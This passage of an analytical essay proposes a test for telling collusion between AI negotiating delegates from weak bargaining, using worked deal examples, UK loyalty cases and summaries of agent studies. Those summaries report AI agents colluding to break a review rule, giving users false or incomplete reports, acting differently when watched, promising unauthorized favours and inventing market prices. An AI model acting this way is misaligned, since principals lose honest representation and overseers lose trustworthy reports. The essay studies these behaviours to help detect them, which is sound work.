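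Even that baseline depends on the other party. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91.4% of the profit when it bought from another copy of itself, but only 61.2% when it bought from Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Someone who used the first figure to judge a typical purchase from Gemini would wrongly conclude that Qwen had given away about 30 percentage points of the profit.

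## The two criteria applied to hard cases

A principal can rarely work out exactly what two loyal delegates would have agreed. It has a better chance of finding out whether a deal left it worse off than it already was, and whether the delegates wasted something they knew about. A test of a deal can use these two conditions:

- *No loss*: each principal, fully informed, prefers the deal to its alternative to agreement and to any deal already open to it.
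- *No known waste*: the delegates knew of no feasible deal that both principals, fully informed, would have preferred.

A deal that fails either condition is collusive only if coordination between the delegates caused the failure and they accepted it for the sake of something other than their principals' interests. If one delegate alone caused the failure for such a reason, that delegate was disloyal. If neither delegate caused it for such a reason, the bargaining was just weak.

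This combined test is a new proposal that nobody has tried on real deals, but its parts are familiar. The no-loss condition works like the veto in Raiffa's post-settlement settlements, which lets either side keep the deal it has. The waste condition uses the Pareto frontier but counts only deals the delegates knew about, because honest delegates often miss the others. The question about causes follows Rose and colleagues, who ask what agents would have done without communicating, and Nakamura and colleagues, who compare colluding agents with the same agents in normal operation.

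In the test, a deal is "feasible" if the principals could sign it and carry it out, even if the delegates would refuse to arrange it without a bribe. A better deal is "known" if at least one delegate knew of it. If the seller's delegate alone realized that fast delivery could replace the warranty, and kept quiet to finish by Friday, the deal contains known waste, but the buyer's delegate did nothing wrong.

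*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that it may be hard to ascribe intent to collude to basic AI systems, such as trading algorithms. Whether an agent knew of a better package is a bit easier to check. An investigator can look for the package in the agent's private notes, or give a copy of the agent the same information and ask whether it can improve the deal.

The table applies the test to the deals delegates have made so far, plus one with a finder's fee. The best package is fast delivery without the warranty. Unless a row mentions another offer, each principal's only other option is its alternative to agreement, worth 10 to the buyer and 8 to the seller.

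| Deal | Gains (buyer, seller) | No loss? | No known waste? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft | 15, 9 | yes | yes | Passes, but the bargaining was weak, because neither delegate found the better package |
| Best package at 90 | 22, 16 | yes | yes | Passes |
| Best package at any other price above 82 and below 102 | 38 in total | yes | yes | Passes, because the price only divides the total |
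| Best package at 101, with the draft still open | 11, 27 | no | yes | Fails, because the buyer could have had 15; the cause decides whether it was collusion |
| Fast delivery with the warranty at 102, after an offer of the best package at 90 | 13, 19 | no | yes | Weak bargaining, because the buyer's delegate followed a mistaken instruction without questioning it |
| Best package, brokerage fee of 24 | 8, 6 | no | no | Collusion, because the delegates traded their principals' money for referrals |
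| Best package, brokerage fee of 18 | 11, 9 | yes | no | Collusion, for the same reason |
| The same, while the buyer's delegate hides an offer worth 20 | 11, 9 | no | no | Collusion over the fee, and disloyalty by the buyer's delegate over the offer |
| Best package, brokerage fee of 6 | 17, 15 | yes | no | Collusion, for the same reason as the larger fees |
| Best package, finder's fee of 6 | 20, 12 | after the draft, yes | no | Collusion, unless both principals gave informed consent |

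The verdicts on the brokerage assume that the delegates wanted the referrals. If both had thought the brokerage necessary, a deal with the same figures would be weak bargaining. The test also covers only the two principals, so a deal that passes can still harm their customers.

### A finder's fee for a better deal

Suppose the draft is ready to sign when the delegates discover the better package. They switch to it and keep a finder's fee of 6 for themselves. The buyer pays 92 and the seller receives 86, so the buyer gets

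112 − 92 = 20

and the seller gets

86 − 74 = 12

The buyer is 5 better off than under the draft, and the seller is 3 better off. But the delegates know that their principals could have the same package without the fee. At a price of 89, for example, the buyer would get 23 and the seller 15. This is collusion because the delegates knowingly took 6 of their principals' money for themselves.

The delegates might reply that they earned the fee, because without it they would have signed the draft and both principals would be poorer. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). After a very rich Georgian businessman died in 2008, an investment company began helping his family recover assets hidden around the world. Three men who worked for the company and a related partnership disparaged both firms to the family, resigned,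 and took over the work, making a profit of $179 million.

Under the *profit rule* in English law, people who owe a principal a duty of loyalty must hand over any profit they make from their position unless the principal gave fully informed consent to their keeping it. The three men asked the court to consider whether they could have made the same money without being disloyal. The court refused, and Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, called such arguments "illegitimate and irrelevant speculation".

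The rule is meant to deter. Lord Briggs cites a case from 1726 in which a trustee held a lease for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court still made him account for it, because trustees who could keep such leases would have little reason to renew them for anyone else. Finder's fees create a similar problem, because delegates who can charge for improving a draft have a reason to write bad drafts. In the example, they would earn nothing extra by proposing the best package first, and 6 by proposing it second.

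The law leaves some room to reward useful work. The trial judge let the three men keep 25% of the profit for their effort and skill, which left them owing about $134 million. At the same rate, the delegates would keep 1.5 of their 6, though a court would decide the allowance on the facts of each case.

A finder's fee is fine if both principals agree to it in advance. They might promise a fee of 6 for any large improvement on a draft, because they think their delegates would otherwise stop looking. The fee then pays for the search, and the principals can't have the improved deal without paying it.

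Valid consent is harder to get afterwards. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025) concerned car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders. The customers' claim of bribery failed because the dealers owed them no duty of loyalty. Someone hired to negotiate for a principal normally does owe that duty. Partial disclosure is then not enough, as the law firm Cooley explains in *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions*. Delegates who tell their principals only that "a fee of 6 applies" have left out the most important fact, that the same package is available without the fee.

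### The one-sided deal, with and without a draft

At 101, the best package gives the buyer 11 and the seller 27. If no other deal is open, the package passes. The buyer does slightly better than its alternative, and no other deal would please both principals more, because a lower price would cost the seller money.

If the buyer could still sign the draft, which is worth 15 to it, switching to the deal at 101 would raise the total from 24 to 38 but leave the buyer 4 worse off. The deal would then fail the no-loss condition, although any price below 97 would have left the buyer better off than under the draft.

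The cause could be collusion, such as a promised job, or disloyalty by a buyer's delegate in a hurry to finish. It could also be an honest mistake. A delegate who thought speed was worth 17 to the buyer would have estimated the buyer's gain at 16, slightly more than under the draft.

The same price can pass or fail depending on whether the buyer has the draft, because the draft changes what the buyer can prove. With it, the buyer can show that it had 15 and gave it up, whereas without it the buyer can only say that a better negotiator might have got more.

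The seller could also withdraw the draft before proposing 101, perhaps after noticing how little it would gain from the draft. The buyer would then choose between 11 and 10, and a loyal delegate might recommend the 11. If the buyer's delegate had arranged the withdrawal, the buyer should still compare the deal with the draft, just as it should count an offer that its delegate hid.

A delegate who agrees to 101 in exchange for a job has colluded, whether or not there was a draft. But without a draft the deal still passes, so a pass doesn't rule out collusion between the delegates over the price.

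### A fair gamble that turns out badly

Suppose the cost of the best package depends on the price of steel. The cost will be 60 if the steel price falls and 88 if it rises, with equal probability, so the average is still 74. At a fixed price of 90, the seller would gain either 30 or 2. The seller is a small firm and dislikes that much risk, while the buyer is large enough not to mind it. The delegates therefore agree on a price that rises and falls with the price of steel.

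| Steel | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 75 | 37 | 15 |
| Dearer | 103 | 9 | 15 |
| Average | 89 | 23 | 15 |

Compared with a fixed price of 90, the seller gives up 1 on average to the buyer for taking on the risk. The price of steel then rises, and the buyer ends up with 9, less than if it had walked away.

The deal still passes, because a fully informed principal knows the odds but not the result, and an average of 23 was clearly better than 10. The buyer lost a reasonable gamble, and its delegate did nothing wrong.

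Delegates could use a gamble to disguise a bad deal. Suppose the buyer's delegate had seen a reliable forecast that steel was 90% likely to get dearer. The buyer could then expect only

0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.8

If the draft was still open at its fixed price, a buyer who knew about the forecast would have taken the draft and its 15. The deal would then fail the no-loss condition, even if steel happened to get cheaper and the buyer made 37.

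The refund clause from the earlier example is a different kind of gamble. The seller charges 2.5 more and refunds 10 if the machine falls short, which the buyer thinks is 40% likely and the seller 10%. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that agreement is less convincing in cases like this. People who trade because their tastes differ can both be right, but if they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper therefore adds a requirement to the usual definition of a Pareto improvement. There must be some set of beliefs that, if everyone shared it, would lead each of them to expect a gain from the trade by their own preferences.

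The refund clause fails this requirement. If x is the chance of a shortfall, the buyer expects to gain

10x − 2.5

and the seller expects to gain

2.5 − 10x

The buyer gains only if x is above 25%, and the seller gains only if x is below 25%. The clause is a bet because there is no shared estimate of x at which both gain.

A bet isn't waste, since whatever one principal loses the other wins. But if the same deal was available without the betting clause, then with better information, one principal would have preferred that deal, so the bet breaks the no-loss condition. Nobody can say which principal that is until someone has a good estimate of x. Two delegates who passed on their principals' honest opinions have not colluded, though they should have compared their evidence before betting.

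The clause can meet the requirement if it changes what the seller does. Suppose a shortfall would cost the buyer 20, and both sides put the chance at 25%. To reduce the risk of owing a refund, the seller spends 1 on extra testing, which cuts the chance to 15%. The price goes up by 3. The buyer saves 2 in expected losses, expects 1.5 in refunds and pays the extra 3, so it gains 0.5. The seller collects 3, expects to refund 1.5 and spends 1 on testing, so it also gains 0.5.

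Sometimes nobody has a sensible estimate to share, as with a machine of an entirely new design. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, accept that the requirement of a shared estimate may be too narrow for people facing this kind of uncertainty. A principal should therefore be slow to condemn a delegate for an unusual clause about something nobody could have predicted.

### A concession for future goodwill

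Suppose the buyer has offered 90 for the best package, and the seller's delegate replies that 86 will do, "for the sake of the relationship". The seller then gets 12 instead of 16. Whether this fails the no-loss condition depends on whose relationship it is, the seller's or the delegate's.

If the seller owns it, the concession may be a good investment. Perhaps the buyer will need two more machines, each worth 8 more to the seller than its alternative, and the lower price raises the chance of getting both orders from 30% to 70%. The concession costs 4 and brings in

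0.4 × 16 = 6.4

on average. A fully informed seller would approve. But suppose the seller's delegate will meet the same buyer's delegate next month on behalf of another client, and the two understand that the favour will come back then. The seller has then paid 4 for something that belongs to its delegate, and the two have colluded against it.

Professional negotiators often face this temptation. Gilson and Mnookin observe that clients are unlikely to litigate against each other again, while their lawyers are repeat players. A law firm's reputation can outlast the lawyers who built it, because younger lawyers in effect buy a share of it by accepting lower pay early in their careers. A client who gives something up to improve that reputation may never need the firm again.

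In a 1986 exchange in a New York University law journal, Guggenheim quotes a private defence lawyer, Sam Adam, who said he could probably get "every last one of my clients a break" if he was on good terms with a prosecutor. All the clients gained if the prosecutor was simply generous, but if Adam had recommended a poor plea bargain to one client to keep the prosecutor friendly, that client would have lost out for the benefit of the others.

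Guggenheim suspected public defenders' offices of making such trades, because their lawyers constantly appear before the same judges and prosecutors. Bamberger disputed this. She also complained that Guggenheim expected defence lawyers alone to resist the pressure and did not criticise the judges and prosecutors who applied it.

A delegate could also pool goodwill openly. A purchasing agent might tell every client that it sometimes concedes small points and collects the favours later. A client with many purchases still to make would probably gain too and might well agree, but a client with only one machine to buy should refuse.

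AI agents have begun to make such trades. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that bargain through private channels, describes an agent that offered to raise its bid in a future round "as a thank-you for the flexibility". In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents rate one another after each negotiation and use the ratings in the next. If an AI delegate kept such ratings while working for different people, one person's concession could improve another person's terms.

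Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents. In one kind of game, an engineer and a manager bargained over an hourly rate and the length of a contract. One agent offered to cut the rate to $100 in return for guaranteed follow-on work. Pan and colleagues count this as misbehaviour because follow-on work was outside the agent's scope. Only about 1% of agents proposed or accepted such terms.

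The engineer might have been glad of the extra work, but the manager's agent had no authority to promise it. The engineer's agent was therefore offering money for a promise that nobody had to keep. An informed principal would value goodwill at what it will probably bring in, and an unenforceable promise from a stranger is often worth close to nothing.

### A joint gain from an unauthorized disclosure

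The buyer has told its delegate not to reveal that the production line is idle. When the talks get stuck on the unsigned draft, the delegate reveals it anyway. The seller's delegate realizes how much speed matters to the buyer and offers fast delivery instead of the warranty. They settle at 90, so the buyer gets 22 instead of 15.

The deal meets both conditions even though the delegate broke its instructions, so the buyer can sign the deal and find another delegate.

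The delegate was lucky, since its counterpart could have used the secret to push the price up to 101, leaving the buyer with 11. If the chance of that was p, the disclosure was worth

22 − 11p

on average. This is more than 15 as long as p is below about 64%, so the delegate could argue that it took a sensible risk. But the buyer may have had reasons that the delegate couldn't see. Perhaps it was also negotiating a loan and didn't want the bank to hear about an idle factory. Even if the seller's delegate behaves well this time, the seller will remember the weakness when the buyer needs spare parts.

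The delegate also had safer options. It could have said, without explaining why, that speed mattered more than the warranty, or it could have asked the buyer for permission. The two firms could also have used a neutral party like the one Yang and Nyarko tested.

The disclosure is not collusion, because the delegate was trying to get the buyer a better deal. It would have been collusion if the other delegate had paid for the secret, even if the price had then settled at 90 by chance. In the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Rukhadze*, Lord Leggatt states a rule that covers both versions. People with a duty of loyalty must not use their principal's information for their own benefit or for any other unauthorized purpose, and if they do, they must compensate for any loss or hand over any profit. The well-meaning delegate caused no loss and made no profit, so the buyer would have nothing to recover.

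A good result is poor evidence that an agent behaved well. Pan and colleagues looked for six kinds of misbehaviour, including false reports to the agent's own user and invented deadlines. None correlated meaningfully with how much the agent earned.

### When nobody has full information

No principal knows everything relevant to a deal. A buyer, for example, may never learn the seller's costs. Philosophers' objections to informed preference matter less for judging deals made by machines than for judging whole lives, but a test based on informed preference is no use if nobody can gather the facts it requires.

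Many verdicts require few facts. Suppose the delegates add a fee of F that does nothing for their principals. If the principals drop the fee and split the saving equally, each is F/2 better off, whatever the package is worth or costs to provide. Anyone who can show that the delegates knew the fee was useless has therefore shown known waste, without having to learn what the deal is worth to either side.

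To compare the deal at 101 with the draft, the buyer needs only its own figures. It gains 12 from faster delivery, loses 3 by giving up the warranty, and pays 13 more:

12 − 3 − 13 = −4

The deal fails if speed is worth less than 16, so the buyer's estimate of that value could be quite wrong without changing the verdict.

A harder problem is that the principal learns many of the facts from its own agent. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, another AI model played the user and talked with the agent during the negotiation. Agents gave their users false or incomplete reports in about 13% of these runs, from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, which the seller had never said. Agents might treat real people differently, but a principal applying the test should get its facts from the negotiation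 record where it can.

Someone has to bear the doubt that remains about what an informed principal would have preferred. The three men in *Rukhadze* pointed out that courts routinely reconstruct what would have happened, because they can't otherwise measure the loss from a broken contract. The court still refused to let disloyal people use such reconstructions to keep their profits. Principals could follow a similar rule, under which doubt counts in favour of a delegate that was open about its conduct, but not one that hid the relevant facts and so caused the doubt.

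### Delegates who don't look

The draft passes because delegates who never search for a better package don't know of one. A lazy delegate could conclude that it is safe not to search.

The condition could instead cover every deal that the delegates *should* have known about. That would catch lazy delegates, but it would also fail many honest deals. The law treats care and loyalty as separate duties. A careless negotiator may have to pay damages, or may never get another client, without having betrayed anyone.

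If the two delegates instead agree not to work out what each package costs, so that both can finish early, they have knowingly reduced their principals' chances for their own convenience. The simplest way to fix the test is to treat delegates as knowing whatever they agreed not to look for. The draft would then fail the test and count as collusion.

Principals can also make laziness riskier for delegates by ordering a search for missed terms after the deal. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, most pairs had agreed only on a price, but public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the AI model's 152 interviews. The model may have raised the idea itself, and some people didn't want it. Still, if a short interview turns up a valuable term, the delegates probably didn't try hard to find one.

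Even if the search finds nothing, the delegates may not have done well. Yang and Nyarko describe an earlier study of negotiation software in which 14 pairs with inefficient deals reached the stage where they could improve them. Only six reopened their deals, and three improved them.

### The division of the gain

The best package passes at every price above 82 and below 102, so the test has nothing to say about fair division.

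This is partly unavoidable, because even fully informed principals disagree about the price. A principal who thinks its share is too small has to judge it against the loyal-bargaining baseline, which is usually a wide range.

Delegates who accept a worse price in return for a personal benefit, like the one who agreed to 101 to get a job, are a more serious problem. The buyer can address it by judging the benefit separately from the deal. Under the rules that the UK Supreme Court applied in *Rukhadze* and *Hopcraft*, a delegate who owes a duty of loyalty and secretly takes a benefit from the other side has broken that duty, whether or not the price was bad. The buyer has to find out about the job, but doesn't have to prove that loyal delegates would have settled at 90.

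That approach fails if there is no payment to find. Two AI delegates might go easy on each other out of habit, or because each recognizes the other as a copy of the same model. Their principals could then judge the deal only by the price and the record of the negotiation.

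## Telling collusion from weak bargaining in practice

The buyer's delegate who agreed to 101 may have wanted the job that the seller's delegate offered, or may just have bargained badly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate these possibilities mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one delegate and only the delegates act. Every outcome gives payoffs to both delegates and principals, and a delegate's loyalty depends on how closely its payoffs match its principal's.

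### Loyal cars in a traffic jam

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on its route gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff to 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road.

| | Second car takes the motorway | Second car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
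| First car takes the beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beach road, their total would rise from 6 to 8. The car on the beach road would get less than 3, but they could toss a coin to decide which one takes it, and each would then expect 4.

If the passengers' payoffs are the same as the cars', both cars are loyal and each makes the best choice available to it, but the passengers still lose. A car can also fail its passenger on its own, by taking the motorway when the passenger wanted to see the sea or by miscalculating which route is better.

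Sourbut and colleagues measure four things, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | A delegate's preferences with its principal's |
| Individual capability | A delegate's result with the best and worst it could have got, given what the others did |
| Collective alignment | The delegates' preferences with one another's |
| Collective capability | The delegates' combined result with the best they could have reached together and the worst that self-interest would produce |

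To calculate individual alignment, they put both sets of payoffs on a common scale and measure the distance between them. With the scaling in their experiments, the score works out as

1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the delegate's payoffs and the principal's across the possible outcomes. Suppose the only possible deals for the machine are the best package with a brokerage fee of 0, 6, 18 or 24. A delegate who cares only about referrals, and gets more of them from a higher fee, would score almost 0, because the buyer gains less as the fee rises.

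The two cars on the motorway score 1 for individual alignment and individual capability but 0 for collective capability. The coin toss would raise their collective capability to 1.

The loss from poor cooperation can be far larger than in the traffic jam. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly loyal and individually capable delegates can lose almost the entire range between the principals' best and worst payoffs. Suppose Able and Baker's lawyers would get their clients 100 each if both disclosed everything and 1 each if both hid something. If only one hid something, that lawyer's client would get 101 and the other client 0. Hiding is always better for a lawyer's own client, so both lawyers hide something and each client gets 1, a disastrous result that involves no bribe or favour.

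Loyal delegates who cooperate perfectly, maximizing their own combined payoff, will reach a deal on the principals' Pareto frontier, but that deal may badly favour one principal. Suppose the buyer pays its delegate 10% of its gain from the machine, while the seller pays only 5%. Lowering the price of the best package from 90 to 84 would earn the buyer's delegate another 0.6 and cost the seller's delegate 0.3. With a secret payment of 0.4 from the buyer's delegate to the seller's, the lower price would leave both delegates better off and the seller 6 worse off. Each delegate's commission is perfectly aligned with its own principal's interests, but the difference in rates gives the delegates a reason to collude. With equal rates, a price change would only move commission from one delegate to the other, so they would not have this reason.

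### A limit on the principals' loss

Sourbut and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m(1 − IA) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first part covers disloyalty. IA is a delegate's individual alignment, m is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure used for preferences. The part in square brackets covers lack of skill, and r converts it from the delegates' scale to the principals'. CC is the delegates' collective capability, w* is their best possible average payoff, w₀ is the worst they could get in an equilibrium without individual mistakes, and wₑ is the worst they could get with the mistakes they make. The remainder R is zero if every delegate's payoffs convert to its principal's at the same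 rate or if all the delegates want the same thing.

For the loyal cars, only cooperation is missing. The limit is

(1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1

which is exactly what each passenger loses compared with the coin toss.

In these terms, delegates who collude have low alignment and high collective capability, because they work well together for the wrong purpose. Weak bargainers have high alignment but lack individual or collective capability. Either problem can cause the same loss, so the size of a loss doesn't identify its cause.

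Measuring the causes separately is harder. In tests on random games, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment from a sample of outcomes much more easily than capability, because delegates who always play the same way may never reveal what more capable delegates would have achieved. To estimate capability, they had to assume that an observer could watch the delegates both alone and together. But their estimates of alignment also assumed that the observer could see the delegates' payoffs. A principal usually knows roughly what a good deal looks like, but not what its delegate would get from a brokerage.

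### How common bad deals are without collusion

A bad deal is weak evidence of collusion because honest delegates also make many bad deals. Even the best model in Liu and colleagues' test came close to the Pareto frontier in only about a fifth of its deals. Suppose that 2% of delegate pairs collude and never come close to the frontier, while the other pairs fall short 79% of the time. A deal that falls short then raises the probability of collusion from 2% to only about 2.5%.

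Evidence that rarely appears without collusion is much more useful. Suppose half of colluding pairs exchange referrals but only 1% of honest pairs do. If the principal also finds referrals, and the two signs are independent, the chance of collusion rises to about 56%.

People miss good deals even when they have no delegate who could betray them. Yang and Nyarko's participants bargained for themselves, and most pairs still accepted a revised deal. In the experiments that Thompson and Hrebec reviewed, people who preferred the same outcome on an issue failed to agree on that outcome about one time in five.

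A delegate with no motive to accept a bad deal can still accept one that is worse than walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a model that became less selective about deals during reinforcement learning. The reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal beyond the model's reservation price, so training did not teach it to prefer walking away. Such a delegate would fail the no-loss condition because of its training rather than collusion, so its principal should complain to the developer.

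### Judging the process as well as the result

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores how an agent bargains as well as what it gets. In its two tasks, an agent either arranges a meeting for its user or buys a product. The *outcome score*, from 0 to 1, is the share of the available value that the agent gets for its principal. The *process score* is how often the agent does what a simple, competent advocate would do at the same point, such as checking the calendar before answering, opening with a favourable offer and conceding only after trying better options.

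Splitting both scores at 0.5 gives four types of result.

| | Careless process | Careful process |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

All four models nearly always completed the task. In the calendar task, more than half of each model's results were robust, with 63% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models did much worse at buying. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of purchases, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in roughly 90%. In most purchases, the seller got nearly all the available gain. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the purchases, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

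Nobody had offered these four agents anything for losing, but a principal who saw only the prices might have suspected all of them of working for the seller.

The process score helps show why a deal is bad, but it would probably miss a delegate that colludes carefully against its principal. Such a delegate can still check the calendar, open with a tough offer and protest a few times before giving in. Microsoft would classify it as ineffective, along with honest agents that tried and failed.

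The tasks also don't test whether an agent is good at finding joint gains. The buyer and the seller negotiate only the price, so whatever one gains the other loses. For the meetings, Microsoft made the other side's preferences the inverse of the user's, so no slot is better for both sides than another, and every possible agreement is on the Pareto frontier. An agent could get top marks and still never propose trading a warranty for faster delivery.

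### Training delegates to push harder

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) present SocialRL, a method for training small models to be better advocates. They trained Qwen3-4B on six tasks, two of them adapted from Microsoft's benchmark, and rewarded it only for its own side's outcome. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls, and in CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. The job interview task covers salary and four other terms, and in the Craigslist task, a buyer and seller haggle over a price. Scores run from 0 to 1.

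| Task | Before training | After training on that task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Job interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |

GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 on this version of the marketplace, although it had given away nearly everything in Microsoft's version. The two versions are set up differently, so a very low score may be due to the test as much as to the delegate.

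Before training, 62% of the small model's opening messages in the marketplace revealed the most its principal could pay or mentioned the budget, and its first offer averaged 96% of that maximum. After training, the leaks almost entirely disappeared and the first offer averaged 36%. An outsider who compared the two buyers might have suspected the untrained one of collusion, though it was only bad at bargaining. Training also taught the model to support its offers on Craigslist by citing market prices, some of which it made up because it had no market data.

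These scores cover only the trained side, so they don't show whether the two sides gained more or less in total. The share of talks that failed is partial evidence. In the calendar task, a model trained on the marketplace arranged a meeting 92% of the time, and the model trained on the calendar did so 74% of the time. The calendar-trained model got its principal the best slot in 38% of tasks, up from 16%. If the other side's values are the exact reverse of the principal's, any meeting is worth 1 to the two sides together and a failure to arrange one is worth 0. On that assumption, the average total fell from 0.92 to 0.74 even though the principal did better.

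In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, reinforcement learning reduced the share of games that ended without a deal to 0.5%, from 4.5% for a version trained only by imitation.

The scoring of failed talks may explain part of the difference. In the calendar task, the worst available slot and no meeting both scored 0, so the model lost nothing by refusing a slot that its principal could have used. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms and scored no deal at −0.3, below the worst possible contract. One 12-billion-parameter seller improved its average score from 0.525 to 0.601 and learned to open with a proposal that covered most of the terms at once, which leaves room for trades between them. But we can't tell from the seller's score alone how much of the improvement came from better trades and how much was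 taken from the buyer.

Pan and colleagues provide more indirect evidence by comparing agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user. On average, the agents with a user bargained harder and earned 13.7% more. The gain was about 36% when they haggled over one good and 26% when they split $100, but close to zero in CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, where doing well also depends on finding good trades. This fits the idea that toughness mainly moves value from one side to the other. But it isn't a clean test, because the agents with a user made larger concessions in CaSiNo and less aggressive opening offers in Deal or No Deal.

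Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominance helped agents claim value but did not necessarily help them create it. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, profit-trained agents wasted some of the available gain when they faced each other. Still, a delegate that cares only about its own side has a reason to look for joint gains, because a larger total makes it easier to get more for that side. Training for advocacy probably does the most damage when both delegates have had it and neither will give way. To test this, experimenters would have to train both delegates, use tasks with several terms, and report what each principal gets.

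### Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose the two firms discover their delegates signed the best package with a brokerage fee of 18, and both delegates insist they thought the payment wouldn't be safe without a brokerage. The firms could run five tests. Most involve repeating the negotiation, which is practical mainly with AI delegates.

| Test | Suggests collusion | Suggests weak bargaining |
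|---|---|---|
| Replace one delegate | The remaining delegate refuses the fee with its new counterpart | It accepts the fee from anyone who proposes it |
| Remove the private channel | Both principals do better | They do no better, or do worse |
| End the referrals | The fee disappears | The fee stays |
| Compare the deals they considered with the one they signed | They had worked out the same package without the fee | They never thought of it |
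| Show the full record to the principals | It contains talk of referrals that neither delegate reported | It matches what the delegates reported |

Each result has other possible explanations, so a principal should run more than one test.

#### Replacing one delegate

Replacing one delegate can help tell collusion from weak bargaining, because a weak delegate should do badly against most counterparts, while a private arrangement needs both of the delegates who made it. The replacement should be about as skilled as the delegate it replaces, since honest delegates also get different results from different opponents. If the two delegates went easy on each other because they were copies of one model, the replacement should be a different model.

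In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried replacement on pairs of AI agents that check each other's code. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters and each message can hold only 200, so this rule always requires the agents to reject. But the agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, so accepting earns them more. Cahyono calls it collusion when both accept anyway.

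For each of three models, he saved 15 histories after the pair had colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows either the percentage of rounds in which both agents accepted or the percentage of verdicts in which one agent accepted.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept while the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
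| Both accept after a notice that the reward has ended | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Both accept in pairs that never had a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The old agent accepts beside a newcomer, without the reward | 73 | 99 | 56 |
| The newcomer accepts, without the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one agent therefore ended the collusion, but the agent that stayed kept breaking the rule. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

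The test is harder to interpret when a delegate has learned to accept brokerage fees with one partner, because it may go on accepting them from strangers and then look merely gullible. Testing a second copy of the delegate that has no memory of the earlier deals solves this problem. If the copy refuses the fee and the original accepts it, the original's history explains the difference. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, but removing only part of the memory usually didn't.

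#### Removing the private channel

Delegates can use a private channel to arrange favours or to find trades. If the principals do better when the channel is removed, the delegates were probably using it against them. If the principals' total instead falls from 38 to 24, the delegates needed the channel to discover that speed mattered more than the warranty.

Nakamura and colleagues ran a version of this test on 19 models by adding a private channel between two agents in a team. They kept the instructions and problems otherwise the same, and nobody suggested collusion. An AI judge's rating of how collusive the conversations looked rose by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. The two agents' advantage over the rest of the team rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce, and the average change was also indistinguishable from chance. A principal who read only the messages would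 have been more worried than the results justified.

The private channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. A better comparison would give the agents a second channel of the same size that their principals can read. If the fee appears only when the channel is private, extra conversation isn't the reason for it.

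#### Changing what the delegates stand to gain

If the brokerage stops sending clients to the delegates and they immediately stop using it, they were almost certainly using it for the referrals. But if they keep using it, they may still have colluded at the start. In Cahyono's experiment, most pairs kept accepting after they learned that the reward had ended, while pairs that had never had a reward never accepted. The firms should therefore repeat the negotiation from the beginning, with fresh copies of the delegates that never hear about referrals.

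They can also test the delegates' excuse by giving them a safe and free way to pay. Cahyono did something similar when he removed the limit on messages so that complete logs could get through. He also planted errors in one agent's work. Partners that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents without a memory never did. The colluders had been responding to a rule they couldn't follow, and Cahyono considers their first lapses a reasonable adaptation. Similarly, delegates may have been honest if they drop the brokerage as soon as they have another safe way to pay, but if they keep it, safety was not their reason for using it.

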